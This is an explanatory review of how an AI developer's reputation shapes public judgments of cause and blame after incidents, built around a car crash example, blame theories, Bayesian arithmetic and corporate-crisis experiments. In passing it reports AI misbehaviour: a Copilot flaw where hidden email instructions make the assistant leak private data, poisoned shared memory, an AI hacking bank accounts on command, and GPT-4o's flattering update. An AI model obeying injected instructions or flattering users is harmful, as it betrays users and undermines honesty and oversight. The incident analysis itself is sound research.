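# How a developer's prior reputation shapes who is blamed after an AI incident

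## What is being asked: cause, blame and reputation

When an AI system is involved in an accident, people usually form a view of the cause before anyone has examined the evidence. Many already have an opinion of the company that built the system. Research on the psychology of blame and on company crises can address how much that opinion shapes their view of the cause. The answer matters to regulators, courts and engineers who want to learn from accidents.

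Suppose a car with its driver assistance switched on leaves the street and hits a wall. The driver says the software made the car speed up by itself. The manufacturer has data from the car but has published none of it, and no camera recorded the last few seconds. The available evidence fits both a software fault and a driver pressing the wrong pedal.

Once readers know who the manufacturer is, they may suspect the driver's foot if they associate the firm with dull, careful engineering, or the software if they associate it with large promises and quarrels with regulators, even though the facts of the incident are the same. This is an ambiguous incident, meaning one where the available evidence fits two or more causes about equally well. The driver's story is a first account, meaning the explanation that circulates before investigators have examined the physical or digital evidence.

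Few researchers have varied an AI developer's reputation and measured how people's judgments change. Much of the evidence therefore comes from crashes of automated and partly automated cars, or from companies unrelated to AI, and applying it to AI developers requires some caution.

### Cause and blame

An attribution is a judgment about what or who caused an event. Blame is a judgment that someone is at fault, and it takes into account what they intended, foresaw or could have prevented. Suppose the data from the wall crash show that the software opened the throttle. That settles the attribution, but not how much blame the company deserves. It deserves little if the fault came from a freak combination of sensor readings that no reasonable test would have caught, and a lot if its engineers saw the same lurch in testing and it sold the car anyway. If the data instead show that the driver fainted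 onto the pedal, the driver caused the crash but did nothing wrong.

Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe (2012) put these questions in order in what they call a step model of blame. People first decide whether an agent caused the event, and then whether the agent meant to. If the act was intended, blame depends on how well the agent's reasons justify it. If it was unintended, blame depends on whether the agent should have prevented the event and whether the agent could have. Nobody meant the car to hit the wall, so blame for that crash depends on the last two questions.

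Software fits awkwardly into this scheme. According to Stafford's (2015) summary in *Persuasive blame and third party blame*, the 2014 version of the theory holds that blame always falls on an agent, never on an object. Yet people will assign some blame to an AI system when asked. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, told British and American participants about a user who ordered an AI system to make money by hacking bank accounts, which it did. On scales from 0 to 100, participants gave the AI an average of 62 as a cause and 47 for blame, and gave the user 82 and 87. Another version of the story added a developer who had found the danger in testing and released the system anyway. Participants then rated the user and developer about equally as causes, but blamed the user more.

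It is less certain that people work through the steps in order. *Blame, Cause, and Counterfactuals*, a reply to the 2014 theory, argues that blame and causal reasoning influence each other. Three experiments in *Counterfactuals, Control, and Causation* suggest one way that considerations relevant to blame can affect causal judgments. Participants rated people who had relevant knowledge as more of a cause than people who lacked it but had done the same thing, even when nobody had acted immorally or meant any harm. Participants could think of more ways the knowledgeable person might have prevented the outcome. A car company knows far more about its software than a driver does, so people might rate it as more of a cause whatever its reputation.

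Judgments about cause also seem to have a strong influence on blame. Mandel (2009), in *Predicting blame assignment in a case of negligent harm*, tested whether ratings of causality, controllability or foreseeability predicted blame, and only the ratings of causal impact did. None of this work on knowledge and negligence concerned AI firms, but it does mean that researchers who measure only blame cannot tell whether a bad reputation changed what people thought happened or only their willingness to forgive it.

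### Driving systems and the agencies that investigate them

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) separates cause from blame in its rules. It investigates accidents to find their probable causes and recommend ways to prevent more, but under the Code of Federal Regulations (2021), its purpose is not to determine anyone's "rights, liabilities, or blame". It also cannot regulate. Transport Topics' *NTSB Wants Tesla to Limit Where Autopilot Can Operate* reported that the board's chair had written to Tesla, saying the company had still not responded to recommendations made four years earlier.

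The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) regulates vehicles, looks for safety defects and can seek recalls. It can work on the same crash as the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), as it did after a Tesla hit a house in Katy, Texas, in 2026, but the two agencies answer different questions. A car may have a defect that calls for a recall even if the driver also made a mistake, while the NTSB may name several probable causes for one accident.

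Both agencies deal with two kinds of driving system that the public often confuses. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* distinguishes between them. Driver assistance (Level 2 on the industry's scale) can steer and control speed, but a human must supervise at all times. Automated driving (Levels 3 to 5) is meant to perform the whole driving task within set conditions, without the driver's involvement. The wall crash involved driver assistance, so the driver was responsible for supervising the car and could be to blame. A passenger in the back seat of a driverless taxi usually would not be.

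In draft testimony for a Senate committee, the NTSB (2019) warned that product names such as Autopilot (Tesla), ProPilot (Nissan) and Pilot Assist (Volvo) can add to public confusion about how automated a car is. Someone who thinks the car was driving itself will judge a crash with a different idea of what the driver could have done.

NHTSA also requires manufacturers to report certain crashes, including any that set off an air bag, if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. The wall crash could easily qualify, but its entry would show only that the system had been on shortly before impact, not what caused the crash.

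### Reputation and record

Prior reputation is what people believed about a firm before the incident, whether or not the belief was accurate. A firm's record is its documented past conduct and incidents. Reputation can differ from the record because people rely on old news, a founder's personality or very little information. The record can also mislead. NHTSA cautions that a manufacturer whose cars send back detailed data may report more crashes than one that relies on customer complaints, because it learns of more of them. The agency also does not adjust the counts for the number of cars on the road or the miles they drive. A company that monitors its fleet closely can therefore appear less safe than one that does not, and newspapers that print the raw totals may give it a worse reputation.

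Mishina, Block and Mannor (2012), in *The path dependence of organizational reputation*, argue that people distinguish between an organisation's capabilities and its character. Capability reputation is what people believe about a firm's competence, and character reputation is what they believe about its honesty and care for others. In the wall crash, capability bears most directly on whether the software is likely to have failed. Character bears on whether the company would have sold a car with a known fault, and on whether to believe it when it says that the data clear its product. An AI developer can easily have a good reputation of one kind without the other, for example if it is known for both brilliant engineers and evasiveness. *Capability reputation, character reputation, and exchange partners’ reactions to adverse events* (2019) argues that the two also have different effects on how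 the parties that deal with a firm respond after something goes wrong. Both papers are about companies in general.

### The candidates for cause

People could blame others besides the software and the driver for the wall crash. The list of candidates is longer for incidents involving AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks by themselves using tools such as a web browser.

| Candidate | In the wall crash | In an incident with an AI agent |
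|---|---|---|
| Model or software | The program opens the throttle unprompted | The agent misreads a request and deletes files |
| Developer | Engineers skip a test that would have exposed the fault | The company trains the model on feedback that rewards bad behaviour |
| Deploying company | A rental firm puts off a software update | An employer gives the agent access to accounts it does not need |
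| User | The driver presses the wrong pedal | Someone gives a harmful or careless instruction |
| Victim | A pedestrian runs into the road and the car swerves | An account holder leaves a password where the agent can read it |
| Third party | Another driver forces the car off the road | An attacker hides instructions in a web page that the agent reads |

The AI Incident Database, a public collection of news reports about AI failures, records developers and deployers separately, although they are often the same firm. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) quotes the database's definitions of a developer as whoever produced all or part of the system and a deployer as whoever is responsible for it in use. The database counts an event as an incident if there is an alleged harm, or near harm, in which an AI system "is implicated". The wall crash would qualify on the day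 it happened. The OECD's stricter definition requires that the development, use or malfunction of an AI system led to the harm, directly or indirectly, so someone has to attribute the harm to the system before the event counts.

People judge software separately from its developer, even though the software wouldn't exist without the people who made it. When Carro and Lagnado added the developer to their story, ratings of the user fell while ratings of the AI hardly changed. Similarly, a news report that mentions the manufacturer might reduce the blame placed on the driver, even before it says anything about the manufacturer's past.

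One event can have several causes. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, describe a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, that could let an email with hidden instructions make the assistant leak private data. In such an attack, the attacker writes the email, the software around the model fails to filter it, and the model follows the instructions. Torkestani and Mansouri (2026), in *When the Algorithm Becomes the Brand Crisis*, argue that conventional models of company crises do not fully specify how people assign responsibility when it is spread in this way across the system, developer, deployer, vendor and user.

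### Why the facts are often unclear

After an AI incident, the party with the best evidence is often one of those that may be to blame. Outsiders can see what the system did, but the developer or deployer has its logs, hidden instructions and written reasoning. These records may not be kept for long. Ezell and colleagues note that Anthropic by default kept inputs and outputs for 30 days, or up to two years where it detected a breach of its usage policies, and that Anthropic and OpenAI also offered some customers an arrangement under which the companies store nothing. Records from cars are similarly uneven, since many driver-assistance systems record little about whether they were on.

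Sometimes the victim cannot tell whose AI system was involved. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) describes an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in which the responsible vendor turned out to be OpenAI. The attack traffic gave Hugging Face no standard way to identify the vendor, and the link to OpenAI emerged only when two investigations converged.

When control is shared, the cause of an incident can be hard to identify even with better access. In the wall crash, both the driver and the software could work the throttle. When several AI agents pass work to one another, according to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), the record may be incomplete, or the decisive step may be hard to identify even in a complete record. Sometimes there is no decisive step, because the harm came from many actions that were each reasonable. The visible failure can also suggest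 that the wrong part of a system is at fault. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey, cites a study in which false entries planted in a shared memory produced behaviour that looked like a fault in the model itself.

Investigators can try to find the cause of an AI incident by reproducing it, but this can require the same model version, settings and inputs, and the developer may have updated the model since. Even with full records, they may not find the cause. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model flatter users excessively. The company had its own documentation and could test the model, but it wrote only that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, "may have played a part" in combination.

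Other cases are explained quickly, but the explanation may come from the developer. When xAI's chatbot Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations in May 2025, xAI traced the behaviour to a change in the chatbot's standing instructions. The cause of an incident can be clear to the developer and ambiguous to everyone else, who must judge the developer's character to decide how far to take its word.

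### Three claims and how to test them

The complaint that people judge AI accidents by the name on the product contains three claims, each of which needs its own evidence:

1. A developer's prior reputation changes what people take to be the cause of an incident.
2. It does so most when the facts are unclear.
3. It makes their judgments less accurate.

An experiment can test whether reputation changes causal attribution. The researcher describes the same incident to all participants, tells half that a well-regarded firm made the system and half that a poorly regarded one did, and asks about cause and blame separately. Only a difference in the causal ratings supports the claim, since groups that differ on blame may still agree about what happened. Real company names make the result harder to interpret, because participants may also be reacting to the firm's size, nationality or famous chief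 executive. An invented firm with a described history reduces this problem but is less realistic. Comparisons of news coverage are weaker evidence than either kind of experiment, because no two firms have the same accident. Carro and Lagnado's experiments are useful on cause and blame but cannot show whether reputation changes attribution, because they named no company and spelled out each party's part to keep ambiguity low.

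To show that reputation matters most when facts are unclear, a study must vary both the firm's reputation and the quality of the evidence, and find that the gap in blame between firms with good and bad reputations is larger when the evidence is poor. A large gap in an ambiguous case is not enough, because the gap might be just as large in a clear one. Even a positive result would not prove that people are biased. Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on evidence, a sensible judge also relies more on prior knowledge when the new evidence is weak.

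Accuracy is the hardest of the three to test. It requires a record of what people believed early on and a later finding by someone who saw the data, for enough incidents to show whether people who relied on reputation were wrong more often than they would have been without it. One notorious crash in which the public suspected the wrong party is not enough, because a reputation that matches the firm's real record could mislead in that case and still help in most. The later finding must also be about cause, because a data recorder can show who pressed the pedal but not who was at fault. Such findings are scarce outside transport. Richards and colleagues point out that most incidents in the AI Incident Database have no investigators' report, so tests of accuracy have to rely heavily on car incidents.

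## Theory: when a firm's record is evidence and when it misleads

Few people would think it unfair to suspect a driver who hits a wall after already hitting two others by pressing the wrong pedal. The same reasoning can apply to a car company whose software has opened the throttle by itself before. Using a firm's past to explain a new accident can therefore be reasonable, and anyone who claims that reputation misleads people needs a standard for how much weight the past deserves. Probability theory supplies one, and psychologists have described several ways people might depart from it. Their experiments mostly concern individual people, though a few concern companies in general. None of those discussed here concerns AI developers.

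### Inferring a cause from past events

The psychologist Harold Kelley proposed in 1967 that people attribute an effect to whatever is present when the effect occurs and absent when it does not. Kelley (1973) later drew this work together in *The processes of causal attribution*. The theory, known as the covariation model, has three cues, which McArthur (1972) illustrated in *The How and What of Why* with John, who laughs at a comedian. Consensus is high if other people laugh at the comedian too. Distinctiveness is high if John laughs at hardly any other comedian. Consistency is high if John has usually laughed at this one before. If nobody else laughs at this comedian, but John always does and laughs at every other comedian too, the explanation probably lies in John.

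McArthur gave 64 Yale students sixteen short events of this kind with all three cues, and gave another 23 students the events alone. When consensus and distinctiveness were low and consistency was high, participants attributed the event to the person 86% of the time, against 24% without the cues. When all three were high, they attributed it to the comedian (or whatever the person was reacting to) 61% of the time, against 18% without the cues. When consistency was low, they more often attributed the event to the circumstances of the moment.

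The developer of the car that hit the wall can take John's place:

- **Consistency** is whether the same system has sped up unprompted before, in similar conditions.
- **Distinctiveness** is whether the fault is confined to this product. It is low if the developer's other products fail in the same way.
- **Consensus** is whether rival firms' systems do the same thing.

The case against the developer is strongest if the car has lurched before, the developer's other models lurch too, and rivals' cars do not. If rivals' cars hit walls just as often, a shared cause becomes more likely, such as a common supplier or drivers who misunderstand what driver assistance does. If nothing like it has happened before, the cause may be something unusual about that street that day. The same comparisons apply to the driver, whose two earlier crashes in cars without the software would point away from the developer.

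Chang and Rim, in *Systemic Attribution Explanation for Negative Crisis Spillover*, similarly adapted these terms to companies in general. They treated consistency as a firm's history of similar crises and consensus as how common such crises are in its industry. In two experiments, a history of crises made participants less likely to see the new one as an industry-wide problem, while a high rate of crises among other firms made them more likely to. Timothy Coombs's situational crisis communication theory (SCCT) holds that the responsibility people assign to an organisation determines the damage to its reputation and the best response. Chang and Rim note that SCCT represents distinctiveness by a firm's prior reputation or its past relations with the public. This fits only loosely, because distinctiveness concerns what a firm's other products actually did, and a reputation can be false.

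Judging covariation also requires facts that most people never see. To know whether crashes are associated with the software, an observer needs the crash rates with the software on and off, and a list of a firm's past crashes gives neither. People may also neglect the cues they have. In McArthur's experiment, consensus accounted for only about 6% of the variation in how often participants blamed the event on the person, compared with 22% for distinctiveness and 16% for consistency. If the same is true of companies, people will give too little weight to rivals' records, which are the best defense for a firm whose problem is common to its industry.

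McArthur gave participants every cue, so the study could not show whether people look for them unprompted. In *A closer examination of causal inference*, Orvis, Cunningham and Kelley (1975) assumed that people expect the cues to come in a few set patterns. If so, someone who has heard only that a firm's cars have crashed before might assume the rest of the pattern, including that rivals' cars do not crash.

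### What people expect and feel once they have a cause

Weiner (1985) argued in *An Attributional Theory of Achievement Motivation and Emotion* that how people respond to an event depends on three properties of the cause they settle on. Locus is whether the cause lies inside or outside the person or firm, stability is whether it will last, and controllability is whether someone could have changed it. A company's habit of skipping tests is internal, stable and controllable. A freak combination of sensor readings is unstable, and the company may have had little control over it. The driver's use of the pedals is external to the company.

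Stability affects what people expect next. Weiner cites research on faulty products in which buyers who blamed a bad company expected to be disappointed again and wanted their money back, while those who blamed a bad shipment were content with a replacement. Controllability affects anger. In a survey Weiner describes, more than 85% of the episodes that had made people angry involved either an act they considered deliberate and unjustified or an avoidable accident. *Relating Covariation Information to Causal Dimensions through Principles of Contrast and Invariance* connects Kelley's cues to properties of causes, including stability and control.

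These properties suggest how a reputation could maintain itself. If a software fault makes a well-regarded firm's car hit a wall, people may call the fault a one-off and not expect another. They may see the same fault as typical of a poorly regarded firm. Identical failures would then widen the gap between the two firms' reputations. Weiner observes that people get angry at those who fail through laziness and pity those who fail through lack of ability, so a reputation for carelessness should bring more anger than one for weak engineering. People seem unlikely to pity a car company, though, since a firm that cannot build safe software can still choose not to sell what it builds.

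Weiner calls the findings on these three properties "definitively replicable" in a later review, *The Contributions of an Attribution Approach to Emotion and Motivation*. These findings describe what follows from a cause, but people can classify the same cause differently. One reader may see a software bug as a passing slip, while another sees it as the product of a rushed company culture. In his theory, Weiner allows for this disagreement but does not claim that reputation decides it.

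### When blame comes before cause

In both Kelley's and Weiner's theories, people find a cause and then react to it. Mark Alicke's experiments suggest that the reaction can also change which cause they find. In *Culpable Causation* (1992), Alicke had 174 students read about a man who hit another car at a junction while speeding home to hide something from his parents. In one version it was an anniversary present, and in the other it was a vial of cocaine. Each story also included a second possible cause: spilled oil, a stop sign hidden by a branch, or another driver who ignored a stop sign. The man's motive didn't affect how the cars collided, yet 69 of 87 participants named him as the primary cause when he was hiding cocaine, compared with 43 of 87 when he was hiding the present. Even when the other driver had run the stop sign, 17 of 29 named the man if he was hiding cocaine, compared with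 8 of 29 if he was hiding the present.

Asking participants to pick a single cause, as a headline writer often does, may have enlarged the effect, because a modest shift in opinion can then change many answers. When participants instead rated how much of a cause the man was, from 0 to 10, the averages were much closer, at 6.5 and 5.7. The experiment also varied the man's motive on the day of the crash rather than his prior reputation.

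In *Culpable Control and the Psychology of Blame*, Alicke (2000) proposed the culpable control model, in which people assess how much control someone had over a harmful event but also react immediately to the people involved. These reactions can come from the evidence or from factors outside it, including reputation. A negative reaction to someone makes people want to blame them. They may then accept weaker proof, read the evidence as more damning than it is, or look for evidence that supports the blame.

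Sometimes people seem to assign blame before they judge cause. In another experiment that Alicke describes, a homeowner shoots a man he takes for an intruder. Participants thought the homeowner's two beers and bad mood had played a larger part when the victim turned out to be his daughter's boyfriend than when he was a violent burglar. But these causal ratings did not explain the difference in blame between the two versions. Alicke concludes that participants blamed the homeowner first and adjusted their view of the causes to fit. So even if people assign a disliked firm a larger causal role, that may not be why they blame it.

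People can judge an act harshly without disliking the person who did it, because they expect that person to behave badly. In Alicke's example, an ambiguous act looks more selfish when the person has a history of selfishness. According to the model, these distortions are greatest when the evidence is weak or ambiguous and smallest when it is clear, so the model is directly relevant to incidents like the wall crash.

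But Alicke limits the model to cases where there is no doubt that the person took part. Alicke, Rogers and Taylor (2018), in *What Is Blame and Why Do We Love It?*, likewise observe that most theories of blame concern offences known to have occurred. In the wall crash, nobody yet knows whether the software did anything. The model applies most directly to later questions, such as whether the company should have tested more. Applying it to whether the software or the driver opened the throttle requires an extra assumption.

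### The case for using the record

Bayes' rule shows how far a firm's record should affect the answer to that last question. Suppose a car from firm A and a car from firm B have the same wall crash. Before seeing any evidence about either crash, a well-informed observer thinks there is a 40% chance that software caused A's crash and a 10% chance that it caused B's. For simplicity, the only other possible cause is the driver's use of the pedals. All numbers in this example are invented.

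The rule is easiest to use with odds, which divide the probability that the software did it by the probability that it did not. For A the odds are 40 to 60, or 2 to 3, and for B they are 10 to 90, or 1 to 9. The observer then multiplies the odds by the likelihood ratio of each new piece of evidence, meaning how many times more probable that evidence is under one cause than under the other:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

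Suppose the only evidence is the driver's statement that the car sped up by itself. If a driver who pressed the wrong pedal would be as likely to say this as one whose software failed, the likelihood ratio is 1, so the probabilities stay at 40% and 10%.

Now suppose investigators recover a log from the car showing that a foot was pressing the accelerator. The log could be wrong, but such a record is 20 times more probable if the driver pressed the pedal than if the software opened the throttle, so the likelihood ratio for a software fault is 1/20. The odds of a software fault fall to 1 to 30 for A, a probability of about 3%, and to 1 to 180 for B, or about 0.6%. The gap between the firms shrinks from 30 percentage points to less than 3, although A's odds are still six times B's.

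If the starting figures are right, software causes 40 of every 100 such crashes in A's cars and 10 of every 100 in B's. An observer who ignored the firms' records and estimated 25% for both would be wrong about each. Treating two firms differently on the same evidence can therefore be more accurate.

The record still doesn't show that A's software caused this crash. If there is a 40% chance that it did, the driver is still the more likely cause, and a newspaper that blamed the software for every such crash would be wrong 60% of the time. A sensible observer can suspect A more than B and still say the cause is unknown. Courts also limit the use of past conduct, partly for reasons other than accuracy.

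The starting figures measure the share of such crashes that software causes, not how good the software is. Suppose both firms' software causes two wall crashes per billion miles, but A's drivers cause three by pressing the wrong pedal and B's drivers cause eighteen, perhaps because B's pedals are closer together. Software would then cause two of A's five crashes and two of B's twenty, which gives the starting figures of 40% and 10%. Those figures would be correct, but it would be wrong to conclude from them that A writes worse software.

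### Counting the record twice

In the argument above, the record affects the judgment once, through the starting odds. People may also let it affect how they read the evidence. Suppose they find the driver's uninformative statement convincing because the car is A's. They treat it as 3 to 1 evidence against the software, and the odds against A's software rise from 2 to 3 to 2 to 1, a probability of about 67%. They take the same statement about B's car for an excuse and treat it as 3 to 1 evidence in the software's favour. The odds against B's software fall from 1 to 9 to 1 to 27, or about 4%.

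| What the observer has | Firm A | Firm B | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| The record alone | 40% | 10% | 30 |
| The record and an uninformative statement, read correctly | 40% | 10% | 30 |
| The record and the same statement, read in light of the record | 67% | 4% | 63 |
| The record and the pedal log, read correctly | 3% | 0.6% | 3 |

The statement contained no information about the cause, yet it has more than doubled the gap and turned A's software from an unlikely cause into the more likely one. This is double counting, which we would expect under Alicke's model if a bad reputation makes people read ambiguous evidence as damning. People who do this may feel they have two reasons to suspect A, its past and the driver's account, when its past is the only one.

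Clear evidence removes most of this error's effect. If observers who have made the error later see the pedal log and read it correctly, they put the probability that the software was at fault at about 9% for A and 0.2% for B. They are still too suspicious of A, but they no longer think its software is probably at fault. The error does the most harm before such data come out, or if they never do.

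It is correct to read evidence in light of a firm's reputation when the firm's past changes how probable that evidence would be under each possible cause. Suppose the company announces that its data clear the software. An honest firm might say this in 90% of cases where the driver was at fault and 10% of cases where the software was, so its statement has a likelihood ratio of one-ninth for software fault over driver fault. If a firm would say it in 90% of cases either way, its statement is no evidence about the cause. Character reputation matters here because the evidence is the firm's own word. It should not change how people read a skid mark, or the driver's statement if drivers of both firms' cars are equally reliable.

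### Other ways to go wrong

An observer can do the arithmetic perfectly but start from the wrong probability. If people believe B is reckless because its founder quarrels with regulators, they may start at 40% when B's record supports only 10%. Uninformative evidence would leave that error uncorrected. After seeing the pedal log, they would drop to 3% when the right answer is 0.6%, so the error would make little practical difference. A record can also include an earlier mistake. If people blamed A's software for several unexplained crashes because they already distrusted A, and then cite those crashes as proof of A's bad record, they are counting the same distrust twice.

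The record may also be accurate but concern a different kind of failure. A fine for mishandling customers' data might be evidence about a firm's honesty but hardly any about its throttle control. Kelley's distinctiveness cue helps to judge whether such a record is relevant. If a developer's products fail in many different ways, there may be a common cause, such as poor testing, which makes its other failures relevant, but they are much less relevant if they come from one bad product among many good ones. This problem could be severe for AI developers, because a company may be known for its chatbot's false statements when the incident involves an agent that deleted files.

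Finally, people may look for evidence selectively. In a study Alicke describes, participants read about a subway passenger who felt threatened by four teenagers and shot at them, killing one. Some participants were told that the teenagers were gang members, and others that they were star athletes collecting money for their team. Participants could then choose three of four witnesses whose testimony they wanted to read. Two of the four favoured the prosecution and two the defence. Of those told the teenagers were athletes, 75% chose more prosecution than defence witnesses, compared with 40% of those told they were gang members.

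A selective search can mislead people who read each piece of evidence correctly. Suppose two prosecution witnesses each triple the odds of guilt and two defence witnesses each cut them to a third. Hearing all four leaves the odds unchanged. Hearing both prosecution witnesses but only one defence witness triples them, the same 3 to 1 error that took firm A from 40% to 67%. After the wall crash, a reader who distrusts A might search for old complaints about its software and never ask about the driver's history. Even if each complaint were genuine, the reader would end up too confident that A was to blame.

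### Whether a good reputation protects or exposes a firm

A good reputation can protect a firm by reducing the responsibility people attribute to it or by limiting the damage to its reputation. Researchers call this the halo effect. Expectancy violation theory instead predicts that people react more harshly to bad conduct when they expected better of the firm.

*The Role of Prior Expectancies and Relational Satisfaction in Crisis* (Kim, 2014) explains that the theory began with the study of personal space, and applies it to BP's 2010 oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico. People have prescriptive expectations, which come from social norms and apply to everyone, and predictive expectations, which come from what they know of a particular person or firm. Everyone expects an oil company not to pollute the sea, but BP had also promoted itself as environmentally responsible. For people who believed this,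 the spill violated a second expectation as well.

The same theory also gives a reason for leniency. People mind less when a stranger who stands too close is attractive or smiling, because the encounter offers some reward. Kim therefore predicted that people who had been satisfied with BP before the spill would react less negatively. By this reasoning, a car owner who has had ten years without trouble might forgive a fault that outrages someone who knew the company only from its safety advertisements. In a survey of 207 American students, prior satisfaction and both kinds of expectation significantly predicted the response to BP. However, the students were recalling their earlier views after the spill, so their answers may reflect what they felt by then.

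The halo effect should outweigh expectancy violation while the cause is unclear. A good reputation makes it less likely that the firm did anything wrong, and people cannot feel betrayed by conduct they do not believe took place. Expectancy violation should become stronger once the firm is shown to be at fault, especially if its conduct contradicts the quality it was known for. High expectations are no reason to think that a car's software opened the throttle, but they can affect how much people blame the company after learning that it did.

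Nardella, Brammer and Surdu (2020), in *Shame on who?*, found some support for this division by comparing reports of corporate irresponsibility with yearly changes in *Fortune* magazine's reputation scores, which run from 0 to 10. Reported irresponsibility did not lower reputations in general. Firms in the top quarter for social performance lost about 0.32 points for each case in which a court found them culpable, while firms in the bottom quarter lost about 0.65 points for each incident that harmed vulnerable people, such as children or the disabled. Nardella and colleagues conclude that evaluators give good firms the benefit of the doubt until a court rules, but penalise the worst firms without waiting for a ruling. The scores measure how highly executives, directors and financial analysts regard a firm, not what they believe caused an incident.

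A larger fall in reputation does not prove that people feel betrayed, however, because a well-regarded firm has further to fall. Suppose observers are 90% sure that one firm is careful and only 20% sure of another, and then learn that both sold a car with a known fault. If careless firms are 20 times more likely to do this than careful ones, then by Bayes' rule the observers' confidence should fall from 90% to 31% for the first firm and from 20% to 1% for the second. The first firm loses 59 points and the second 19, even if nobody feels angry or sees hypocrisy, and observers still trust the first firm more. To show expectancy violation, a researcher would have to find that people end up judging the well-regarded firm more harshly than the other for the same conduct.

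### What each theory predicts

When the facts are unclear, most of these theories predict that people will be more likely to suspect a developer with a bad reputation, whether they are reasoning well or badly. Observing this effect therefore does little to show which theory is right. Researchers could learn more by asking participants how likely it is that the developer was at fault, both before and after they read an uninformative account of the incident. Participants who use the record once will not change their answers, while the answers of those who count it twice will move further apart.

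The table below adds a firm with a neutral reputation and a starting probability of 25%. "Clear facts" means investigators have established that the software opened the throttle and that the company had seen the fault in testing. Each cell gives the predictions for good, neutral and bad reputations, in that order. The entries for Kelley and Weiner assume that reputation matches the record, and the entry for Alicke extends the model to cases where the developer's part is in doubt.

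| Theory | Judgment | Unclear facts: good / neutral / bad | Clear facts: good / neutral / bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kelley's covariation model | Developer's causal role | Small / moderate / large | Large for all |
| Weiner's theory | Expectation of a repeat | Low / moderate / high | Lower / moderate / higher, if people see a good firm's fault as a one-off |
| Alicke's culpable control model | Developer's causal role and blame | Too low / about right / too high | Similar for all, with a small remaining gap |
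| Bayes' rule, record used once | Probability that software is the cause | 10% / 25% / 40% | Near 100% for all |
| Record counted twice | Probability that software is the cause | 4% / 25% / 67% | Near 100% for all |
| Halo effect, with its counterpart for bad histories, the Velcro effect | Blame | Low / moderate / high | Low / moderate / high |
| Expectancy violation | Blame | Little effect until people believe the firm is at fault | High / moderate / low |

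## Experiments on company crises

Researchers in communication and marketing have tested some of these predictions by giving people news stories about companies in trouble and asking who was responsible. The companies sell things like soup, trucks and solar panels, and none of them develops AI. Most of the experiments build on SCCT, which Coombs designed to help managers decide what to say after a crisis.

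### Crisis types, history and reputation

SCCT sorts crises by how much responsibility people are likely to assign to the firm. They assign very little in a victim crisis, such as a natural disaster or tampering by an outsider, somewhat more in an accidental crisis, such as an unexpected technical fault, and the most in a preventable crisis, which includes both deliberate misconduct and accidents due to human error. For the manufacturer, the wall crash would be a victim crisis if a hacker had opened the throttle, an accidental crisis if the cause had been an unforeseeable software fault, and a preventable crisis if the company had known about the fault and sold the car anyway.

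According to situational crisis communication theory (SCCT), a history of similar crises or a reputation for treating people badly can make any type of crisis more damaging to a firm, and can make an accident as damaging as a preventable crisis. Both lead people to hold the firm more responsible, and both also directly lower people's opinion of it. Lee and Kim (2016), in *The buffering effect of industry-wide crisis history during crisis*, give BP's 2010 oil spill as an example. Under SCCT, a firm can normally play down its responsibility for a technical error. But Lee and Kim argue that BP needed a more conciliatory response, such as an apology or compensation, because the spill was severe and BP had also spilled oil at Prudhoe Bay, Alaska, in 2006.

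To follow this advice, a manager has to know the type of crisis, which depends on its cause, and people disagree about the cause of an ambiguous incident. The theory does allow for some uncertainty. It holds that people tend to adopt the version of events they find in the news, and that a company can more easily establish its own version if the news offers no clear one. Coombs (2013) also warns in *How Theory Informs Practice* that an apology can increase the damage in an ambiguous crisis, perhaps because it sounds like a confession.

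In situational crisis communication theory (SCCT), the manager considers a company's crisis history and reputation only after identifying the type of crisis. An experiment based on SCCT can therefore find that a bad reputation increases blame for a software fault without testing whether that reputation makes people suspect the software in the first place.

### A typical experiment

In most of these studies, participants read a description of a company and a news story about its crisis, then rate how far they agree with a list of statements. Kim (2013), in *Corporate Ability or Virtue?*, gave each of 394 American students one of four descriptions of an invented company, Wallace & Smith Foods. Two descriptions gave the company either very good or very bad ratings for its products and market success, which is capability reputation. The other two gave it very good or very bad ratings for its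 treatment of employees, the community and the environment, which comes close to character reputation.

The students then read that people had fallen ill after eating the company's instant soup. In one version an unknown outsider had put cyanide in the soup, and in the other the company's dirty production line had contaminated it with E. coli. The table shows the students' average ratings, on scales from 1 to 7.

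| Rating | Cause in the story | Good products | Bad products | Socially responsible | Socially irresponsible |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Blame | Outsider | 3.6 | 3.9 | 3.4 | 3.6 |
| Blame | Dirty production line | 6.1 | 6.6 | 5.6 | 6.5 |
| Opinion of the company | Outsider | 4.4 | 2.3 | 4.8 | 2.5 |
| Opinion of the company | Dirty production line | 3.1 | 1.3 | 3.4 | 1.9 |

The cause of the poisoning changed blame by 2.2 to 2.9 points, while the company's reputation changed it by only 0.2 to 0.9. After allowing for the other factors, reputation accounted for 3 to 4% of the variation in blame, but 45 to 51% of the variation in students' general opinions of the company. Reputation's effect on blame was much the same whether two people had died or everyone had recovered.

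The effect on opinions is less impressive because the students had read glowing or damning ratings only a few minutes earlier and probably still remembered them. Opinions of real companies are usually more mixed, and people have held them for longer. The small effect on blame is more informative because it suggests that people who think badly of a company can still judge its part in an accident mostly by the facts, at least when they know them.

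Kim also asked students about the cause of the crisis. They thought it more likely to persist when the company had a bad reputation, by 0.7 points for either kind of reputation. This fits the idea, drawn from Weiner's theory, that people may treat a well-regarded firm's failure as a one-off. Students also thought the cause had more to do with the company when its reputation was bad, by 0.4 points for either kind. Of these two 0.4-point differences, only the one for social responsibility was statistically significant, and Kim concludes that this kind of reputation influences judgments of cause more. But the two differences were the same size, so they are weak evidence that one kind matters more than the other.

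Rating scales like these do not separate attribution from blame very well. Students' ratings of whether the cause lay inside the company and whether the company could have controlled it were so closely correlated (0.83) that Kim combined them. The blame scale covered whether the company was responsible, accountable and at fault. Someone could agree that a soup company is accountable for what it sells while believing that a stranger poisoned the soup. This may be why blame averaged well over 3 even when the company was the victim.

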